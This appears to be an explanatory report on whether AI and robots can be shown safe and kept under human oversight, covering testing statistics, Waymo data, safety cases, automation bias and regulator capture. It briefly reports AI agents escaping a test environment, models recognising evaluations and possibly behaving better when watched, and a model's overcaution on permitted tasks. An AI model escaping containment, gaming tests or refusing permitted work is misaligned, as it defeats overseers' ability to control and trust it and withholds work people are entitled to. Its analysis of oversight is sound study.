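A pause by one developer has a limited effect if others continue. Suppose the leader pauses for $P$ months while its nearest rival, $L$ months behind, keeps working at the same speed. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives later by only

$$\min(P, L) \text{ months.}$$

If a developer with a two-month lead pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only two months and leaves its rival four months ahead. This may even make things worse if the rival is less careful. A developer with an eight-month lead would delay the frontier by the full six months. Anthropic's new condition is based on this reasoning, which is sound, though limited.

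This logic applies only to pauses meant to buy time for society. When a company stops because its own agents are escaping their test environment, it prevents the harm those agents would do, even if its competitors continue. An army similarly gains from grounding a drone that sometimes attacks its own troops. OpenAI's pauses were largely of this kind, so they are weak evidence of whether companies would stop for a shared danger.

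States have occasionally agreed to give up a weapon. In 1995, countries agreed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans blinding lasers, before any army had made them a standard weapon. But blinding lasers offered little that ordinary weapons did not. Autonomous weapons promise a large advantage wherever jamming is common, which makes restraint much harder to agree on.

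### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Rivals are unlikely to slow down together unless each can tell whether the others have. This is extremely difficult with autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. The September definition does not help much, because an inspector has to examine a drone's software to know what it can do. Turkey put on record that the experts' report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft asks each state to investigate its own incidents and does not provide for international inspectors.

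Some limits are easier to check than others. Inspectors can count the drones at a base more easily than they can check the decisions the drones' software makes. Breaking a rule against weapons that target people might also leave evidence in the wreckage and the victims, but investigators could examine it only after the deaths.

For frontier AI, a limit on public release is the easiest to verify, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But it leaves the company free to use the model internally, where an agent can still escape. A limit on very large training runs is harder to verify, though these runs need big data centres, which are difficult to hide because they use a great deal of electricity. Outsiders would also struggle to tell what a data centre was training, or whether a company had found a way to get the same ability from a smaller run.

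## Whether safety can be shown before use

Prior approval works only if a maker can produce convincing evidence that a machine is safe before anyone depends on it. Tests can provide that evidence for common failures, but testing for very rare ones would take impractically long.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability $p$ of failing on every trial, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find how bad the machine could be despite a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

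$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. If a robot carries 300 trays without dropping any, the bound is 1 in 100. The robot may be much better than that, but 300 trays are too few to show it. The rule also works for hours or miles, as long as failures come at a steady rate.

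| Target | Failure-free testing needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot: 0.25 interventions per 100 hours | 1,200 hours | one robot, 50 days without a break |
| Car: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars, about 12.5 years, day and night at 25 mph |
| Aircraft system: one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 copies, about 340 years |

The robot's target comes from Levels of Earned Autonomy, which requires only 400 supervised hours. If those hours pass without an intervention, they show only that the rate is below 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit. The one intervention that the scheme allows would raise the upper bound to about 1.19, nearly five times the limit. Eide and Holt apply their limit to the rate that the care home observes, which is a much weaker requirement than showing that the true rate is below the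 limit.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Distinguishing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers from cars that are 10% more dangerous would take far more driving. With deaths as the only evidence and a 5% risk of error in each direction, it would take roughly 25 billion miles.

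Makers can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. At a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough. But a car that causes fewer injuries could still make a rare, fatal kind of mistake that human drivers don't make.

### Why aviation's target is out of reach of testing

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could confirm aviation's one-in-a-billion target for software. Littlewood and Strigini came to much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and one of their arguments is easy to reproduce. Imagine an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate $\lambda$, so that every value seems equally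 plausible. After $T$ hours without a failure, her beliefs about $\lambda$ have density $Te^{-\lambda T}$. The chance she should give to another $t$ clean hours is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

If $t = T$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who claims it will last a billion hours must have some other reason for confidence.

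Hardware engineers can often infer a very low failure rate for a system from the tested failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one, and tests confirm that each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$. But if even 1% of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fuel, the joint rate is about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher. Copies of one program fail together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied in this way. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to programs that separate teams write for the same job, because showing that these programs fail independently would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

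### Updates that restart the count

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, that the machine stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. A care home would struggle to meet any of them. A thousand trips down one corridor, past the same few residents, provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Supervised hours may also be easier than unsupervised ones, since a nurse watching the robot will probably move a walking frame out of its way.

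Software updates are the biggest obstacle. A robot updated every month runs each version for at most about 730 hours, so it never reaches 1,200 hours. Ten robots with the same software could together reach that total in five days, but Eide and Holt count only hours at the site where the robot will work. Although each rule makes sense on its own, together they mean that one robot in one home may never collect enough evidence.

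Most of the old evidence seems to remain valid after a small update such as a new battery display, but this seems much less likely after a model is retrained. *EmbodiedGovBench* warns that a robot that worked well may fail silently after an update to only one part, because other parts still rely on how the old one behaved. For instance, a new gripping routine might hold trays a little higher and block the camera's view of people's feet. The benchmark proposes checking after each upgrade whether whole sequences of actions still work. This takes less work than starting again, but it finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

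### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from Waymo's published totals and percentages, and the intervals are approximate because they treat the human rate as exact.

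| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can download the data to check the results. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most.

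Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figure is uncorrected, but it depends on very few cases. Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it cannot get the police report in time, and three missing cases would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

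The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a 95% reduction against it does not mean Waymo is that much safer than a sober, attentive driver. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance. Even if its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about a 15% chance ($e^{-1.9}$) of having no serious crashes.

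When an earlier edition of the data came out, Quartz (2026) reported outside analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human figures come from similar streets, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but it limits what anyone can infer about country roads or about snow, which is rare in all five cities. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

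Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely be evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo also pools all its software versions, because each version has too few miles to assess alone. Its record is therefore strong evidence that its cars have been much safer than human drivers on these streets, but weaker evidence about the safety of its latest software.

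The bigger problem for prior approval is that the record exists only because the cars were already on the road. Before release, Waymo has to rely on other evidence, such as simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

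### Whether models respect a robot's physical limits

Robots in care homes have no operating record comparable to Waymo's, so most of the public evidence about the AI models that might control them comes from tests on pictures and text. The best-known are the ASIMOV-2.0 tests, which Eide and Holt cite.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave each model an image and a rule about a robot's body. Under one rule, the robot could lift up to 10 kg with each arm, needed both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and could not lift anything heavier. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. If any point landed on a forbidden object, the answer counted as a violation.

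Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, so the usual summary of "at least 30%" slightly understates them. The test had only 164 pairs of images and rules, which puts the best model's true rate on such tasks between about 31% and 46%.

These rates do not predict how often a working robot would break its limits. Jindal and colleagues generated the images to stress-test the rules, and kept only those in which human raters agreed that at least one object was forbidden. No robot moved, so a separate force limiter could not catch mistakes. Eide and Holt stretch the result when they cite it as evidence that models would fail to refuse a resident who asks for insulin. The test covered payloads, grippers and similar limits, and a model that judges weights badly can still be good at refusing requests for medicine.

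Models did much better when the danger was described in words than when it was shown on video. Three leading models identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but on video GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. A robot on a ward needs to recognize hazards by sight, because nobody will describe them to it.

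The failures were at least partly fixable. More reasoning before answering generally helped, and further training on just 200 examples gave a Google robotics model the lowest violation rate of all. But Jindal and colleagues made those examples the same way they made the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to a real kitchen.

Newer models seem to have improved. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's latest reasoning model for robots follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other frontier models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's controls and asks for human help when it is unsure. These are the developer's tests of its own product.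 In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent outside evidence, tested models on 1,632 tasks based on single images or sequences of frames. A model had to identify the hazard, propose a workable next step and choose the right kind of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or calling a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with fully correct answers on 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences.

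Most of the wrong answers were not dangerous. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful request, and it omitted a needed precaution in only 4.6% of the cases that called for one. It was much more likely to be too careful, holding back or adding conditions in 49.2% of the cases where it could simply have done the task. A care home might prefer excessive caution, but staff who have to step in all day when a robot holds back may start overriding it without checking.

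Even a perfect score on such a test would fall well short of the evidence a high-consequence setting needs. If a model got all 1,092 single-image tasks right, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 0.27%, or up to nearly three errors a day for a robot that makes 1,000 such decisions daily. The answer key is also uncertain. When three more experts labelled a sample of the images, their majority verdict on the right kind of response matched the key in 94% of cases, and a test with that much disagreement about its answers cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a thousand.

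A video generator produced the scenes, because staging real accidents would be unsafe. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of this kind are still mostly run in household simulators, which differ from the conditions in which people will use the robots.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to rely on more than testing. The maker states a claim about a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and reasoning for each. Waymo describes its own safety case in roughly these terms, saying that it divides up the possible hazards, sets a standard for each, and assesses the evidence before deploying its cars.

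Take the claim that a tray robot will not seriously injure a resident by running into her in one ground-floor corridor. The maker might support it like this:

- A controller that the AI model cannot override keeps the robot below a slow walking pace.
- Engineers calculate how hard the robot can hit someone at that speed, and confirm it by driving the robot into an instrumented dummy.
- In 3,000 staged encounters, the robot always stops for a person in its path.
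- After the robot enters service, the home logs every contact and withdraws the robot if contacts are harder or more frequent than the analysis predicts.

The 3,000 encounters show only that the robot misses fewer than about 1 person in 1,000. If residents step into its path ten times a day, it could still touch one every 100 days. The safety case still holds at that rate because the speed limit is supposed to make each contact harmless. The maker can check a speed limit far more easily than a learned model's decisions, so nobody has to test the robot for a billion hours. The monitoring then shows whether the assumptions were right.

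However, this example overlooks the serious risk of falls. A push too gentle to bruise a healthy adult can knock over a frail resident, and a broken hip can kill her. Engineers trying to show that the robot is safe would naturally measure impact force, because that is what robot safety standards cover. Someone trying to show that it is dangerous would probably think of falls within minutes.

Confirmation bias is the best-known weakness of safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who drew up the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

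A regulator can reduce the bias by paying a separate team to attack the case. Developers can partly automate such attacks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a method in which one AI model tries to provoke mistakes from the robot's model while another judges the responses. This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot replace random trials, because an attacker's chosen examples do not show how often a fault would occur in ordinary use. Finding no faults also does not prove that the robot is safe, since the attack may have been too weak to expose them.

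A manufacturer can often make a convincing case that a machine is safe before it is used if the machine has a narrow job and a simple limit keeps its mistakes from doing serious harm. A tray robot might qualify once the risk of falls has been dealt with. The case is much harder to make for a surgical robot, because it has to be able to cut, and limiting its speed doesn't make a cut in the wrong place harmless.

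### Why frontier AI is harder to test

People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some of them want it to do harm. The rule of three is little help against such people because it assumes that real requests resemble the tests. If one unusual wording in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, 30 million clean tests on ordinary requests provide almost no evidence of safety against an attacker who is searching for that wording and will share it once he finds it.

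Developers also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. If it cannot, they can argue that it is safe to release even if its safeguards fail. But a low score supports this argument only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, since better instructions or tools might have raised the score. Once a model completes every task, the test is "saturated" and no longer shows the limits of the model's abilities. The developer then needs harder tasks, which take experts time to write, and the next model may complete those too.

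Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but the possibility that it does makes a good result harder to trust.

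A simple calculation shows how much harder. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other tests reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, so after $n$ clean tests the upper bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Testers usually don't know what share it recognises, so they cannot confidently correct for it.

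It is easier to check what a model can access than what its goals are. If a hospital's software agent has no credentials for changing medication orders, engineers can test that barrier directly, whether or not the model can detect that it is being watched. They would still need to try to break through the barrier as well as inspect it, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them.

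## Whether human supervision still works as machines improve

When tests cannot show that a machine is safe, makers and regulators often have a person supervise it. Supervision helps only if the person notices a failure in time and knows how to respond, and both may get harder as failures become rarer.

### Four ways to involve a person

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to supervise AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and hospitals.

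| Arrangement | What the person does | Tasks that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| No routine human role | nothing during normal running; designers build in limits and fallbacks | balancing a power grid within milliseconds, stopping an electrical failure from spreading |
| Supervisor | watches, and can interrupt or take over | predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Gatekeeper | must approve an action before it happens | restoring or rerouting a service, other decisions where an error could do major harm |
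| Commander | sets goals, limits and the points at which the system must refer a decision to people | crises and disaster recovery |

One system may need several of these at once. A hospital's tray robot could brake on its own, while a porter watches it in the corridors, a nurse approves each entry to a patient's room and a manager decides which wards it may serve. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a gatekeeper by default for hospitals.

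Their scheme is a sensible way to allocate tasks, but they did not test whether people can do the jobs it gives them. It assigns supervisors to systems that are already stable, where a supervisor has the least to do and is most likely to stop paying attention. A gatekeeper who approves 300 trays a day may soon approve them out of habit.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

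- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

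Article 14's requirements are reasonable, but they set no minimum for how often an overseer must catch an error. A nurse could pass a course on automation bias and still approve the wrong dose.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is so hard long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants whose operators had moved from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

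1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. Operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they must also watch the automation.
2. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making her log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
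3. Skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and she will be slower to recall how the plant behaves.
4. She also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.
5. She takes over when something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual just when she has less.

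Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned their skills by operating plants manually, a chance later operators would never have.

She also noticed that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, an operator cannot check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

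Written procedures do not fill the gap because they can't cover every failure. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this point, arguing that designers treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though few procedures or automated systems would work without it.

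### How rarely a supervisor is needed

Suppose a machine needs a person to intervene once in 10,000 hours on average, and a full-time supervisor watches it for 1,800 hours a year. If these events come at random, the chance that she sees none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-T/10{,}000}.$$

About 84% of supervisors will not intervene in their first year, and about 58% of those who leave after three years will never have intervened. Most of the others will have intervened only once.

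A company could assign a supervisor 20 machines instead of one. She would then intervene three or four times a year, which would give her some practice, but each machine would get only a twentieth of her attention.

A system can become safer even as its supervision gets worse, if the machine improves enough. If a machine makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 20% of them, one error gets past her every 5,000 hours. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, and she grows so used to it that she misses 90% of its errors, one gets past her about every 11,000 hours. People are safer than before, but anyone who assumed that she would still catch 80% of the errors would expect one to get past her every 50,000 hours, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of 4.5.

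### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of how supervision failed.

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat instead. The operator had a television programme playing on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react, but this operator looked up about one second before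 impact.

The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The company banned phones and had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The agency cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The crash is imperfect evidence for Bainbridge's argument, though, because the operator was watching television, which is more than letting her attention drift. It is better evidence that a company cannot rely on human supervisors without overseeing them.

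The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking would probably have done better, but Uber had switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it kept the system on, put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

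### A wrong answer about a school bus

The person in Tempe acted too late, but a person who intervened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 made things worse. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a driverless Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

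The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the worker had a poor view, too little time or too many cars to handle. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses the month before. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote workers.

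A wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore require a second worker to confirm any "no", much as Article 14 does for biometric matches. Like an aircraft's second pump, the second worker would add much less protection if a single problem, such as a blurred video, could mislead both workers.

The case also shows why a human decision does not guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase also used in debates about weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the idea into two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. "Tracing" requires that the behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The Waymo followed the worker's answer but presumably not the worker's reasons, since the worker is unlikely to have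 wanted it to pass children boarding a bus. In Tempe, the operator could have intervened at any moment, but for most of the last six seconds she didn't know she needed to.

### Whether doctors lose their skills

The best evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Some doctors use software that marks possible growths on the screen.

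*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design of a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

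The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave similar reasons for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

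| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors had a statistically significant gain while using AI, so the experienced doctors may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

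Skill loss is therefore a real possibility, but its size is uncertain. Both studies followed doctors who had learned to find polyps without AI, so they do not show what happens to doctors who train with the software from the start, the kind of case that worried Bainbridge more.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias does more damage when the advice is wrong and hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), but wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Non-specialists and trainees were more likely to agree with wrong answers, and people deferred more when an answer was harder to verify. The AI's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in a wrong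 recommendation.

Training may reduce automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a randomized simulation of breast cancer assessment, trainee radiologists with more training had roughly a tenth the odds of automation bias that less trained ones had (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 trainees took part, and they read written descriptions rather than scans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

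Governments have often required human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and let them shift blame to front-line staff.

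Green's evidence predates today's language models, and much of it concerns courts and welfare offices rather than machines that can physically injure people, but his remedy still applies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed supervision works, and win public approval. The human supervision would therefore need prior approval as well as the machine.

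### When people and AI do better together

People often perform better with AI. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, doctors in randomized trials have consistently detected more adenomas with AI software than without it. The additional adenomas are mainly very small, and nobody yet knows whether detecting them prevents deaths. Doctors using the software also removed 39% more growths of a type whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer.

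Here, the doctor and the software together can outperform either one alone, partly because the software cannot do the procedure. It marks the screen, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. Results are less encouraging when both do the same job. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The cases gave the model facts that a doctor would normally have to collect, but the doctors still failed to use most of what the model offered.

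A simple formula shows when a human check improves accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of decisions the machine gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Together they are right in a share

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

of cases. This beats the machine alone only if

$$w < c \times \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

As a machine improves, its human supervisor has to be much more selective about when to override it. If the machine is right 90% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she can wrongly change up to 5.6% of its correct decisions before she does more harm than good. If the machine is right 99% of the time, that limit is 0.5%.

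The limit matters less if a needless intervention does little harm. A nurse who needlessly stops a tray robot ten times delays ten meals, but her supervision may still be worthwhile if it prevents one fall. A surgeon who wrongly interrupts a robot halfway through a cut may injure the patient. Human supervision is therefore most useful where stopping is safe and the person can see something the machine can't, such as a resident looking unsteady that day.

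### Designing a job that a person can do

Workload is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose each robot needs help at random times, once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes. A supervisor with 20 robots is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so there is a two-thirds chance that she is occupied when an urgent request arrives. With five robots, the chance is one in six. A regulator could limit the number of machines per supervisor, or set a maximum waiting time and let the company decide how many people it needs. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, so the system should filter them.

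The supervisor also needs time to understand what has happened before acting. If a failure can hurt someone within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Under that rule, a self-driving car's emergency brake would work without relying on a person to notice the danger.

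To maintain skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI but found fewer adenomas than before, so practice may not be enough unless someone measures doctors' results and tells them when those results decline.

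Supervisors must be able to stop a machine without being punished for it. Where stops count against a robot, as they do under Levels of Earned Autonomy, someone outside the ward could decide which stops the robot's behaviour made necessary. People can also overuse the power to stop a machine. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the plant to manual. An employer can respond to overuse with training and a better machine, but if it disciplines people for individual stops, they will hesitate when a stop is needed.

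All of this needs testing with the actual people and machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem for Article 14. One method is to plant harmless faults during ordinary shifts and count how many the supervisor catches. By the rule of three, she would have to catch 60 out of 60 to show that she misses fewer than about 5%. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system that seems to fail often, so testers cannot plant too many faults. Frequent tests would also make the supervisor more alert than usual, so the results would overstate her normal performance.

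The test should also compare how the robot performs with and without the supervisor. If she makes no measurable difference, the safety case should not count her as a safeguard, and the care home will instead need a slower robot, a locked door or tighter limits on what the robot may do.

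## Whether overseers can stay competent and independent

Somebody outside the care home has to judge whether its tests of robots and supervisors were any good. The people best able to judge an advanced machine mostly work for its maker. A regulator can hire some of them, but it can rarely match the maker's pay, and their knowledge goes out of date once they leave the company. The regulator can instead ask the maker's own engineers, whose knowledge is current, to do part of the checking, but they would be checking the company that pays them.

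Overseers can lose their independence through regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribes, because an official who relies on a company's engineers for every explanation may come to see problems as they do.

Capture is only one way for oversight to fail, and the remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

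| Weakness | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | an inspector doesn't realise that a robot's test was too easy | better pay, training, public laboratories |
| Conflict of interest | she realises it, but her next contract depends on the maker | someone else chooses her and protects her job |
| Lack of power | she reports it, but cannot see the test data or stop the robot | legal rights to see, order and halt |

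### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

All these weaknesses contributed to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA.

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf for more than 50 years. It used to appoint them individually, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system in which it authorises a company to appoint and manage the checkers. Boeing had about 1,500 checkers, called "authorized representatives". Boeing managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA, partly to spare the agency's engineers from too many questions.

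An international review in 2019 counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and each engineer had about 62 representatives to oversee.

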